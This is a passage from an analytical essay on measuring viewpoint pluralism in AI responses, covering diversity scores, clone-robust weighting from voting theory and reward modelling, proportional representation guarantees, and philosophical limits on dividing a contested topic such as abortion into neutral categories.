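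Suppose half of a population holds one view and half holds another, unrelated view. The average similarity is 0.5, so the effective number is 2. A scorer then splits one view into two halves, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. If the scorer treats the halves as unrelated, the effective number rises to 2.67. It rises only to 2.05 if their similarity is 0.9, and stays at 2 if their similarity is 1. Splitting a view therefore raises the score only to the extent that the parts differ.

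The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced for machine learning, applies a similar idea directly to a collection of texts, with no categories at all. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $N$ texts, divides every entry by $N$, and calculates the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

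The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of separate viewpoints. If the texts are all unrelated, each eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the score is $N$. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If two of four texts are identical, and the other two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the first pair, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.475, 0.025 and 0. The Vendi score is 2.21, so the near-duplicate raises it somewhat more than it raises the order-2 measure.

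Both measures depend on the choice of similarity function. Embeddings can score a sentence and its denial as 0.94 similar, as in the Claude Shannon example. If a population were split evenly between two such sentences, the order-2 measure would be 1.03 viewpoints and the Vendi score would be 1.14. Both values would indicate near-total agreement among people who disagree completely. A similarity function based on votes, such as how often people who accept one statement also accept the other, would avoid this problem, but most collections of text don't include votes.

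### The same opinions under different measures

Qiyang Yao calculated both cluster counts and Vendi scores for the same set of opinions in *More Is Not More*. Seven language models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users. Some answers came from single calls, some from three-turn conversations in which the model had to give further opinions, and some from discussions among five simulated people. Descriptions of the simulated person ranged from none, to a one-sentence occupation, to a full profile with a biography of about 150 words.

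Software extracted the opinions, embedded them and grouped them with a similarity cutoff of 0.65. DeepSeek's single-call answers without personas averaged 114 clusters per question, while the Vendi score was 26. The order-2 measure would be about 2.5, because the average similarity between two of these opinions was 0.40. Embeddings often give some similarity even to opinions with little in common. If every pair of different opinions had a similarity of 0.4, the order-2 measure could not exceed 2.5, however many opinions there were. An effective number based on embeddings is therefore not a literal count of viewpoints, though it can still be useful for comparisons.

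Comparisons depend on the measure too. Cluster counts and Vendi scores both tend to grow with the number of opinions, so Yao recalculated them on random samples of equal size. The table shows how much each measure rose, averaged over six models, when the simulated people had a full biography rather than no description. The Vendi figures are calculated from the published scores.

| How the models answered | Gain in clusters | Gain in Vendi score |
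|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 46% | 46% |
| Three-turn conversations | 82% | 78% |
| Group discussions | 15% | 33% |

Yao concludes from the cluster counts that personas add almost no new categories of opinion in group discussions. The gain by Vendi score is still the smallest of the three, but it is more than twice as large as by cluster count. For the model Kimi K2.5, the two measures moved in opposite directions, with clusters falling from 110.9 to 104.4 and the Vendi score rising from 34.4 to 41.3. The drop in clusters is small and could be noise. But the opinions also moved further apart on average, which raises the Vendi score and has little effect on the number of clusters.

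The study's main conclusion holds up better. A one-sentence occupation produced most of the total gain in variety for most models, and adding further detail didn't reliably help. The occupation alone accounts for more than half of the gain from no persona to a full biography in all seven models by cluster count and in five of the seven by Vendi score.

Yao also tried two other embedding models, using the average distance between opinions as the measure. The rankings of the experimental conditions correlated with the original ones at 0.88 to 0.96 when averaged over all questions, but only at 0.67 to 0.78 question by question. So the choice of similarity function may affect the score on a single question quite a lot, even though it may matter little for an average over 100 questions.

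None of these measures shows whether anyone holds the opinions. Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward off-topic or implausible opinions. A coverage score avoids this problem by starting from people's views, but it needs protection against near-duplicates on the list.

### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied near-duplicate candidates for decades, because adding one can change who wins. Suppose 60 voters prefer S to L and 40 prefer L to S. If a second candidate much like S enters and takes 25 of the 60 votes, L wins a plurality election with 40 votes to S's 35.

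Other rules favor options with duplicates instead. Under the Borda count, a voter's last choice gets no points, and each step up the ranking is worth one more. With only S and L in the race, S wins by 60 points to 40. Suppose L2 enters and every voter ranks it just below L. The 60 voters who prefer S now rank S, L, L2, and the 40 who prefer L rank L, L2, S, so L beats S by 140 points to 120. A coverage score can be distorted in either direction, since splitting a covered viewpoint usually raises the score and splitting an uncovered one usually lowers it.

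Tideman (1987), in *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*, proposed a test for voting rules that rules out both effects. A group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two members. The definition in *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) also requires that no voter rank an outsider as tied with a member. *Split Cycle* (2020) states the test in two parts. Removing a clone must not affect whether a given candidate outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins, although which member wins may change.

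Plurality and Borda fail the independence of clones test, while instant-runoff voting and the Schulze method pass. Tideman's ranked pairs rule passed in all but a few cases until Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that fixed the remaining cases. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), most other well-studied rules based on rankings fail.

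This definition of a clone depends on how voters rank the candidates, not how similar the candidates look, so it suits a list of viewpoints based on votes. But it is strict, because two candidates are not clones if even one voter ranks a third candidate between them. In a survey of 60 people, somebody will probably do that even when the two candidates are different wordings of the same position.

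### Weights for near-duplicates

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, deal with approximate clones. They had AI benchmarks in mind, where several similar tasks can tilt the overall score, and mention political questions in voting advice apps as another use. Their method takes a set of items, with a distance between every two, and gives each item a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A coverage score could use these weights instead of counting every viewpoint equally:

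$$\text{Coverage}_f(M,x)=\sum_{y\in W(x)} f(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

Here $f(y)$ is the weight of viewpoint $y$. Berriaud and Wattenhofer require the weights to satisfy five axioms:

- Every item has a weight above zero.
- Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights. For example, if all the items are equally far apart, they all count the same.
- Two items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
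- Moving the items slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of an item hardly changes the weights of items beyond a set distance from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that treating close items alike conflicts with a requirement that may seem more natural: that an item and its clones together keep the weight the item had alone. Suppose there is one distant view and three nearly identical ones, and the three share a weight of 1/2. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as a pair of clones, and the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. If all three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. The three views can be arbitrarily close together in both arrangements, so a tiny change of wording could move a viewpoint's weight from 1/4 to 1/6. In the first arrangement, one of the three nearly identical views also counts twice as much as either of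 the others. The last axiom therefore protects only distant items.

Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around each item. Every point inside at least one ball adds one unit of weight, split equally among the items whose balls contain it. Suppose viewpoints L and R lie far apart on a line, and a scorer adds a near-copy of L at a distance of 0.1. With a radius of 0.5, each ball is an interval of length 1. The intervals around L and its copy together cover a length of 1.1, and the interval around R covers 1, so L and its copy have a combined weight of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and R has a weight of 0.48. If system A covers L and its copy, and system B covers R, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.48. The near-copy still breaks the tie between them, but by much less than under equal counting, where they would score 0.67 and 0.33.

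This construction works for ordinary (Euclidean) distance and is slow to calculate exactly. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any distance measure. The extended method links every pair of items within a cutoff distance and treats two items as equivalent if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items. In the simplest version, each class of equivalent items gets the same total weight, which is divided among its members. The final weights are averages over a range of cutoffs.

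In the example with L and R, let the cutoffs run evenly from 0 to 1. Below 0.1 there are three classes, and R has a weight of 1/3. Above 0.1 there are two, and R has a weight of 1/2. R's average weight is 0.48, as before. If someone adds a hundred copies of L, all within 0.1 of each other, R keeps a weight of 1/2 at nine tenths of the cutoffs. The combined weight of L and its copies therefore stays below 0.55, compared with 0.99 under equal counting. This method also avoids the chains that cause trouble when software groups texts by similarity. If A is linked to B and B to C, but A isn't linked to C, all three have different links and stay in separate classes.

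Berriaud and colleagues developed this version to stop coordinated campaigns from flooding news feeds with variations of one claim. A campaign can still gain weight by posting dissimilar messages. Likewise, a position on a viewpoint list can gain weight if it is split along a dimension that the distance measure captures.

The scorer still has to choose the distance measure and the distance beyond which two viewpoints count as unrelated. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of measure to the user. The later paper argues that this choice should be transparent and agreed on, since media companies' revenue could depend on it. People who disagree about a political issue might well disagree about the distances between viewpoints on it too.

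### Clones in training data

Near-duplicates also affect how developers train AI systems. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. The researchers show that the standard method for training these models is not robust to approximate clones. The method ranks answers by how often they win against the others on the list, much like the Borda count, so adding near-copies can change the result.

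Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They illustrate this with a square whose corners stand for possible answers. Answers at three of the corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy together have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone.

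However, the copy gets 0.395 of that and the original only 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the method for this reason. This uneven split could greatly affect a coverage score, because a response that people judged to match only one wording could gain almost all of the position's weight or almost none, depending on which wording it matched.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their weights on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weights, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates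 are in practice.

They describe approximate clones as answers that are close together and that all annotators value similarly. Their proof links the two by assuming that a small change to an answer can change a person's rating only slightly. That is reasonable when the change replaces an adjective with a synonym, but not when it adds the word "not". If distance is measured with embeddings, the assumption is least safe for the political statements that are most important for a pluralism score to distinguish.

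### Guarantees for groups that nobody has listed

Committee elections offer a way to protect groups without naming them first. In 2015 Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced justified representation, a condition for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, it requires that in every group of at least $n/k$ voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one member approves at least one winner.

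For a pluralism score, the candidates are statements and the committee is a response with room for $k$ of them. The carbon-emissions question in OvertonBench had groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. Suppose each group shares a statement that all its members approve, and people approve something in a response only if it covers their group. With room for four statements, a group needs 15 people to have a claim. The answer from o4-mini meets the condition because it covered the group of 49, while the answer from Llama 4 Maverick fails because it covered only the group of 3. Both answers scored 0.33 when each group counted equally.

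The condition requires at least one satisfied member not only in the group of 49 but also in any 15 of them, so at most 14 can go unrepresented. Relabeling the 49 as two or three viewpoints doesn't change this limit, because the condition applies to every group of people who share an approved statement, regardless of how the viewpoints are labeled.

However, the scorer has to choose the group size. If the response had room for eight statements, a group of 8 would be large enough, and o4-mini would fail as well. A scorer could avoid this choice by reporting the largest like-minded group with nobody represented, as a share of all participants. Lower is better, and the share would be 13% for o4-mini and 82% for Llama 4 Maverick.

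Scores also depend on which statements people can approve. Suppose 30 of 60 people want stricter gun laws, but ten approve only a statement about weapon bans, ten only one about background checks and ten only one about waiting periods. No group has the 15 people needed for a claim. If someone adds the statement "Gun laws should be stricter" and all 30 approve it, they have one. A vague statement can cause the opposite problem. If everyone approves "People should be safe", a response that says only that counts as representing everyone. Approval therefore needs a strict standard, such as a rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well a statement represents the person's view.

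Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues address both problems in their 2023 work on generative social choice. A language model writes new statements, so the choice isn't limited to those participants wrote, and predicts how each person would rate them. The method assigns $n$ people in roughly equal numbers to $k$ statements. It guarantees that no group of $n/k$ people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. This holds for every level, so such a group can't be left with a vague statement when its members would all clearly prefer the same specific one. But the result depends on how well the model predicts ratings and finds statements.

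These guarantees are roughly proportional to group size, which doesn't quite match Overton pluralism. With four statements, about three would go to the 49 people who want strict carbon rules, and the group of 8 would not be guaranteed any. An Overton-pluralistic response should still include the smaller group's view if it is reasonable.

### Scoring against individual responses

Another way to avoid forming groups is to check the system's answers against each person's answer. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang and colleagues use this formula:

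$$\text{Coverage}(M,H)=\frac{|\{h\in H:\ \min_{m\in M}\lVert h-m\rVert\le\varepsilon\}|}{|H|}$$

$H$ is the set of human answers and $M$ is the set of the system's answers, all represented as points in the embedding space. Two answers match if they are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest neighbor among the other human answers.

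The researchers also score a second sample of people, whose coverage of about 89% is a more realistic target than 100%. They average over 50 random divisions because the result depends on which people land in which sample. A similar comparison would help other coverage scores too, since it shows how much of a shortfall comes from limited samples rather than from the system.

The radius is the main remaining choice. Yang and colleagues checked it on a sample of human answers, each paired with the nearest answer from a model. For uses of a rope, two people and two language models judged an average of 77% of the covered pairs and 23% of the uncovered pairs clearly similar. For lists of ten unrelated words, the figures were 46% and 14%. The radius therefore separates better matches from worse ones, but many answers that count as covered have no clear match.

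If a score doesn't use groups, nobody can raise it by splitting a group. But it still depends on who answered and how often. If an organized campaign submits 500 copies of a comment, a system that matches the comment gets credit 500 times. A scorer could combine the two methods by giving the human answers clone-robust weights. In the rope example, the system covered three of the four human ideas, but two of those three were about lassoing cattle. If those two overlap as much as L and its copy did, and the other ideas are unrelated, coverage falls from 0.75 to 0.68, close to the 0.67 it would be if someone merged the two by hand.

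### Reporting the score on many partitions

A scorer can also calculate the ordinary coverage score on many partitions instead of one. One option is to start with each person in a separate group and keep merging the two most similar groups until only one is left. Plotting coverage at each step gives a curve of the score against the number of groups. If one system's curve is above another's at every point, that system ranks higher for any number of groups, at least for that way of merging. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the number of groups.

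Suppose four people rate system A's response 5, 5, 3 and 3, and system B's response 4, 4, 4 and 2. The first two people are the most similar pair, and the last two are the next most similar. As in OvertonBench, a group is covered if its mean rating is at least 4.

| Number of groups | Partition | A's coverage | B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each person separately | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Persons 1 and 2 together | 0.33 | 0.67 |
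| 2 | Persons 1 and 2, persons 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Everyone together | 1.00 | 0.00 |

B wins with three or four groups, and A wins with one. Neither result is a mistake, because B satisfies more individuals, while A's enthusiastic supporters raise the average of any large group they belong to.

In some cases the partition can't reverse the order. Suppose every person rates A at least as high as B. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be person $i$'s ratings of the two systems, so that $a_i\ge b_i$ for everyone. Then for any group $G$,

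$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}a_i\ \ge\ \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}b_i$$

If B covers the group, the right side is at least 4, so the left side is too, and A also covers the group. A's coverage is therefore at least as high as B's under every partition of those people. The same holds for weighted coverage and for any other threshold. It also holds if a group counts as covered when most of its members feel represented, because anyone whose rating of B reaches the threshold rates A at least as high.

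Such complete agreement must be rare among 60 people, since one person who prefers B breaks it. But a weaker condition is often enough. Suppose the scorer decides never to split certain small groups. If A's mean rating is at least as high as B's in each of these groups, it is also at least as high in any merger of them, because a merged group's mean is a weighted average of the smaller groups' means. A then does at least as well as B on every coarser partition. In the example, A's means for the two pairs are 5 and 3, and B's are 4 and 3. A scorer who never splits the pairs can conclude that A does at least as well as B, even though B wins when everyone is separate.

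When neither condition holds, the scorer can report the share of partitions on which each system wins. There are 15 ways to divide four people into groups. A wins on three, B on two, and they tie on the other ten. For 60 people there are about $10^{60}$ ways, and nearly all of them group people regardless of whether they agree. The scorer therefore has to decide which partitions to allow, for example only those that group people with similar votes.

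That decision can change the winner. Suppose we admit only the partition that keeps everyone together and those made by splitting neither, one or both of the pairs in the table. A wins one of these five partitions and B wins two. If the pairs in the votes had been persons 1 and 3 and persons 2 and 4, the same rule would still admit five partitions, but A would win two and B one.

For OvertonBench, systems could be scored on the groupings from the 54 combinations of settings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried. Many of the settings probably produce nearly the same groups, so the results wouldn't be independent evidence. A system that wins on 40 groupings may be winning on nearly the same one 40 times, so it would help to report how many are distinct.

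*More Is Not More* has a small report like this for cluster counts, using five similarity cutoffs from 0.55 to 0.75. At 0.55, DeepSeek's single-call answers formed 61 clusters without personas and 103 with full biographies. At 0.75, they formed 183 without personas and 166 with full biographies. Yao explains that at a high cutoff nearly every opinion forms its own cluster, so the count mostly reflects how many opinions the model produced, and these counts weren't corrected for that. The rankings of seven conditions correlated at 0.93 or more between neighboring cutoffs, so they would have looked stable to a scorer who tried only those, but the correlation between the lowest and highest cutoffs was only 0.54.

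## Whether any division of a contested topic can be neutral

Even the scores that depend less on a single list require the scorer to choose, for example, a distance measure, a group size or a set of admissible partitions. Ideally, the scorer would make these choices neutrally, so that nobody could trace a system's score to the scorer's opinions. Whether that is possible depends partly on what "neutral" means.

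### Three meanings of neutral

A list can be neutral in its results, which means that it gives no side an advantage. Take a list on abortion with four entries:

- a national law that guarantees access
- state laws that guarantee access, with no national law
- a national ban with an exception for rape
- a national ban without exceptions

Two entries allow abortion and two ban it, so a response that presents only one side scores 2/4. But three entries call for a national law and one leaves the matter to the states, so a response that presents only national laws scores 3/4, while one that presents only state laws scores 1/4. Adding entries could balance the national-versus-state question too, but people also disagree about other questions, such as public funding and doctors' right to refuse, and each one the scorer balances multiplies the number of combinations.

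A list can also be neutral in its grounds, if drawing it up doesn't require a judgment that people in the debate dispute. Dividing positions on abortion can require such a judgment. Some opponents of abortion don't regard ending a pregnancy to save the woman's life as abortion. They therefore consider a ban and a ban with an exception for her life the same position, while their critics see two positions with very different consequences for patients. A scorer takes a side in this dispute by listing either one position or two.

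Finally, a list can be procedurally neutral if all sides accept how it was chosen, even when they dislike the outcome. Two rival groups might agree to toss a coin to choose between their preferred lists. The procedure would be fair, but the winning list could still produce results that favor one group.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, similarly distinguish neutrality of consequences, intent and justification. They argue that nobody can fully check the first two, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. The consequences of a viewpoint list are easier to check, since anyone with the data can calculate how each system's score changes with the list. Intentions are harder to check, but a scorer who publishes the list before seeing any system's answers at least can't have chosen it to help a favorite.

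### Giving every alternative the same weight

An obvious way to avoid taking sides is to count every position equally, as the coverage score does. The argument against this has three premises: equal treatment requires a set of alternatives, a topic can be divided into alternatives in several ways, and none of these divisions has a better claim than the others. The third premise is the most doubtful, but if all three are true, equal treatment gives conflicting answers and no way to choose between them.

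Probability theorists know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. Joseph Bertrand published a series of paradoxes about it in the late nineteenth century. The best known concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the center is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle.

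In *Indifference*, van Fraassen (1989) gives a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with an edge shorter than 1 cm also has a face smaller than 1 cm², out of a possible 4, and a volume smaller than 1 cm³, out of a possible 8. The probability is therefore 1/4 if all areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Van Fraassen objects that equivalent descriptions of a problem should give the same answer, and he concludes that logic alone cannot assign probabilities.

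The problem also arises for discrete cases, such as viewpoints on a list, when someone merges them. Suppose an unfamiliar process produces either A or B each time, and we watch it twice. The possible sequences are AA, AB, BA and BB. If each has a probability of 1/4, seeing an A the first time leaves the chance of another A at 1/2. If we merge AB and BA into "one of each" and give the three remaining cases 1/3 each, seeing an A first raises the chance of another to 2/3. Both divisions look natural, but a skeptic about learning from experience can appeal to the first and an opponent of skepticism to the second, so choosing between them decides the dispute. This is why Huemer discusses the general form of the example in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*.

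The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied to Bertrand in 1973 that the wording of a problem can settle which alternatives to treat equally. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly larger or a little to the left. Of the three answers, only 1/2 meets this condition. The same idea works for some cube factories. If edges range from 0.5 to 2 cm and we treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that 0.5 to 1 counts the same as 1 to 2, the probability of an edge below 1 cm is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if we start from areas or volumes. But if edges can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in van Fraassen's factory, there are infinitely many equally likely intervals below 1 cm (0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), so the method gives no usable answer.

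The natural symmetry requirement for a viewpoint list is that its structure stay the same when the two sides are swapped, for example by exchanging "legal" and "illegal" throughout. A scorer could adopt this requirement, much as two-sided tests use mirrored prompts. It would rule out a list with five entries for one side and one for the other, but it would allow a list with one entry per side or one with twenty per side. It also assumes that the sides mirror each other. On abortion, one side disagrees internally largely about time limits and the other largely about exceptions, and symmetry doesn't determine how many time limits correspond to an exception for rape.

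Huemer's own reply, in *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, is to use the most explanatorily basic description, the one that comes first in the order of explanation. For example, causes come before their effects and parts before wholes. One of his examples is a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours. The chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely and 2/3 if all average speeds are. Since a car's speed determines when it arrives, the rule seems to favor 2/3. It is less clear which description the rule favors for the cube factory, because the factory may cut its cubes to a chosen length or pour a measured volume of iron into molds.

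Applied to opinions, this rule would divide people by whatever explains their position, such as a belief about when a fetus acquires rights, a belief about a woman's right to control her body, or a distrust of government. The list would record reasons, which lists of stances leave out. But some people may adopt their party's or church's position first and find reasons later. Opponents also dispute each other's explanations. Someone who says she opposes abortion to protect the fetus will not accept a list that files her under "wants to control women". So the rule can narrow the choice of list, but its grounds for dividing people aren't neutral.

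### Counting what two positions have in common

A scorer might instead group similar positions and separate dissimilar ones. Schwarz points out in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle of indifference already relies on some notion of which alternatives are similar, and that this is the tricky part. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" explains why similarity can't come from logic alone.

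If every class of things in a set counts as a property, any two different things in the set have the same number of properties in common. A set of $n$ things has $2^n$ classes, including the empty class and the class of everything, and any two different things belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ of them. Suppose the set has three positions on abortion: legal until 24 weeks, legal until 20 weeks, and banned in all cases. The two time limits share two of the eight classes, the class of time limits and the class of all three positions. The 24-week limit and the total ban also share two, the class containing only those two positions and the class of all three. By this count, the 24-week limit has as much in common with a total ban as it has with the 20-week limit.

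Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out how this leads to a conclusion about similarity:

1. The number of predicates that apply to both of two different things is the same for every pair, and so is the number that apply to only one of them.
2. Every predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't.
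4. Therefore any two different things resemble each other to the same degree.

A predicate here is anything that can be true of a thing, such as "is white" or "is white or square". The first premise is the theorem. The second and third are philosophical claims, and rejecting either blocks the conclusion. Some philosophers reject the second and recognize only a limited set of genuine properties. Blumson objects that several versions of this idea still lead to the same conclusion. On one influential version, each thing has only one property, so no two different things have anything in common.

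He rejects the third premise instead and gives properties different weights. He proposes that "A or B" never counts for more than either A or B alone. This helps with "24-week limit or total ban", which would count for little if either of its parts did. But the constraint leaves most weights open. For example, "red or orange" should presumably count for more than "yellow or purple", which the constraint allows but doesn't require. Philosophers also disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, while Nelson Goodman thought that their importance depends on people's interests.

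*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving more weight to properties that a short computer program can specify, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Goodman's example is "grue", which applies to things first examined before a certain date and found to be green, and to all other things that are blue. "Grue" needs a longer definition than "green" in English, but a shorter one in a language that starts from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling. In a debate where one side speaks of "unborn children" and the other of "fetal tissue", the choice of language is unlikely to be neutral.

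Watanabe's theorem therefore rules out a similarity measure without weights, but it doesn't show that all weights are equally good. Comparing people by their votes also involves weights, which depend on the choice of statements. Suppose Dana agrees with Eli about time limits and with Fay about public funding, and disagrees with each about the other topic. With one statement on each topic, she is equally close to both. With three statements about time limits and one about funding, she agrees with Eli on three out of four and with Fay on only one.

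### Leaving the grouping to an algorithm

Suppose everyone accepts the same distances between people's opinions. A scorer could then hope that a good algorithm would find the right groups. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg showed that three modest requirements for such an algorithm conflict:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
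- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the algorithm produces it.
- Consistency: if people in the same group move closer together or stay put, and people in different groups move further apart or stay put, the groups don't change.

No algorithm can meet all three conditions for any set of two or more people. Richness requires that some distances lead the algorithm to put everyone in a single group and that others lead it to form several. If we shrink all the distances in the several-group case by the same factor, until every pair of people is closer than in the single-group case, scale invariance requires the algorithm to still form several groups. But compared with the single-group case, everyone has only moved closer to members of their own group, so consistency requires the algorithm to form one group, which is a contradiction.

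Single linkage, a method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups, can meet any two of the three requirements, depending on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it is scale-invariant and consistent but not rich. If it stops at a fixed distance, it is rich and consistent but not scale-invariant, because doubling all the distances can change the groups. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it is scale-invariant and rich but not consistent.

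It's not obvious that all three requirements are desirable for opinions. Suppose two towns have the same pattern of disagreement, but the distances between opinions are ten times as large in one of them. A scorer might reasonably find one viewpoint in the town with the smaller distances and four in the other, which violates scale invariance. Consistency is also debatable. Suppose six people form one group, far from everyone else, and then draw together into two tight trios without the trios moving closer to each other. Consistency requires the algorithm to keep them in one group, though many people would now see two.

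Later researchers found ways around the conflict. If the scorer fixes the number of groups, and richness requires only that every partition into that many groups be possible, single linkage satisfies all three requirements. But for a pluralism score, the number of groups is much of what the sides disagree about. Someone still has to decide whether "banned except for rape" and "banned without exceptions" are one entry or two.

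Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David proposed axioms for measures that rate how well a partition fits the data, rather than for algorithms that output one. Consistency then requires only that a partition's rating not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. The contradiction disappears because another partition's rating can rise by more and overtake it. Several measures meet versions of all three requirements, but two acceptable measures can rate different partitions highest, in which case the scorer has to choose a measure.

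If a population consists of two tight, distant camps, most clustering methods will find them, so Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that groups of opinions are unreal or that clustering them is pointless. The theorem mainly matters in unclear cases, where a scorer cannot defend a partition by saying that the algorithm found it.

### Five rules for a list on abortion

Since no formal requirement picks out a single list, a scorer needs some other rule. Five candidates seem worth trying on abortion.

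One way to seek neutrality is to divide the topic as finely as possible, so that no one's view is merged with another's. On abortion, each position could consist of a time limit in whole weeks, from 0 to 39, and a yes or no on four exceptions after that limit (the woman's life, her health, rape, and a serious fetal condition). That makes 40 × 16 = 640 positions, plus one for no limit at all. People who want a total ban without exceptions would have one entry out of 641, as would people who want no limit. A response that endorsed limits between 12 and 24 weeks, with any combination of exceptions, would score 208/641, or 0.32. A response that explained both absolute positions well would score 2/641, or 0.003. Both absolutist camps could reasonably object that the list favors people whose views come in degrees. The division also isn't the finest possible, since counting in days would give 4,481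 positions.

A scorer could look for the division best supported by data by surveying thousands of people, grouping them by their answers and choosing the partition that best predicts answers withheld from the grouping. This avoids inventing positions that nobody holds, and it is probably the easiest rule to defend to other researchers. But people with rare combinations of views, such as those who oppose abortion, war and the death penalty on the same principle, might never form a group. A philosopher might object that the list leaves out positions with good arguments and few supporters. People could also object that the survey asked the wrong questions, and on abortion many would. Campaigners who want the debate to be about health care would write a different survey from those who want it to be about killing.

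The scorer could also let people draw the division themselves, either by asking them which positions belong together or by using the names they already have for themselves, such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". This respects how people see their own views, but those who call themselves pro-life and still want abortion to be legal in early pregnancy would be grouped with people who want it banned entirely. A movement could also gain entries by splitting into several named factions. And people's divisions don't always combine into one. For example, three people might sort three positions: no limit, a 24-week limit and a 12-week limit. If one person groups the first two, another groups the last two, and the third groups all three, then a majority groups "no limit" with "24 weeks" and "24 weeks" with "12 weeks", but not "no limit" with "12 weeks", so the majority's answers don't form a partition.

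Under a negotiated list, organizations on opposite sides would have to agree on every entry. This comes closest to a procedure that both sides accept, and it is valuable for each side to have its opponents agree to a fair description of its view. Those with the most reason to complain are groups left out of the talks, such as a religious minority whose law requires abortion when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life. The two organizations might also prefer to leave out the middle positions, which could draw supporters away from both. To invite every group, the organizer would already need a list of them. The fallback list used if the talks fail also matters, because a side that prefers it has little reason to compromise.

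The last rule is to divide the topic according to the purpose of the score. Suppose a state is about to vote on protecting abortion until 24 weeks, and the score measures whether chatbots help voters understand the arguments. Someone who wants a 12-week limit and someone who wants a total ban may both vote no, but for reasons that voters should hear separately, so the list needs both. If the score only measures whether chatbots predict the result, one entry for "no" is enough. People who disagree with the purpose could still object. For example, a group that wants a total ban may not want an AI company to measure how well a chatbot explains the proposal. This rule still has an advantage over the other four, because a critic who accepts the purpose can show that a particular merger defeats it. The purpose needs to be specific, though, since "representing all reasonable views" would leave the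 scorer free to write almost any list.

### How a list influences the people who judge it

Negotiators, survey designers and raters all judge lists or use them to make judgments, and the lists may influence them. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied how people estimate probabilities when an analyst gives them a list of events that covers every possibility. The estimates were systematically too close to an equal split across whichever events the analyst listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

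*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later study, models this kind of judgment as a mixture of people's evidence and an equal split. In an invented example, an assessor's evidence suggests a 60% chance that the next person in a poll wants abortion to be legal, and the assessor gives that evidence a weight of 0.7 and the equal split a weight of 0.3.

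| Options on the list | Estimated chance of "legal" |
|---|---|
| Legal, illegal | 57% |
| "Legal" split into three options, "illegal" left whole | 64.5% |
| "Illegal" split into three options, "legal" left whole | 49.5% |

(In the second row, "legal" is the total for the three legal options.) The assessor has the same evidence in every row, but the estimate moves from a clear majority to just under half.

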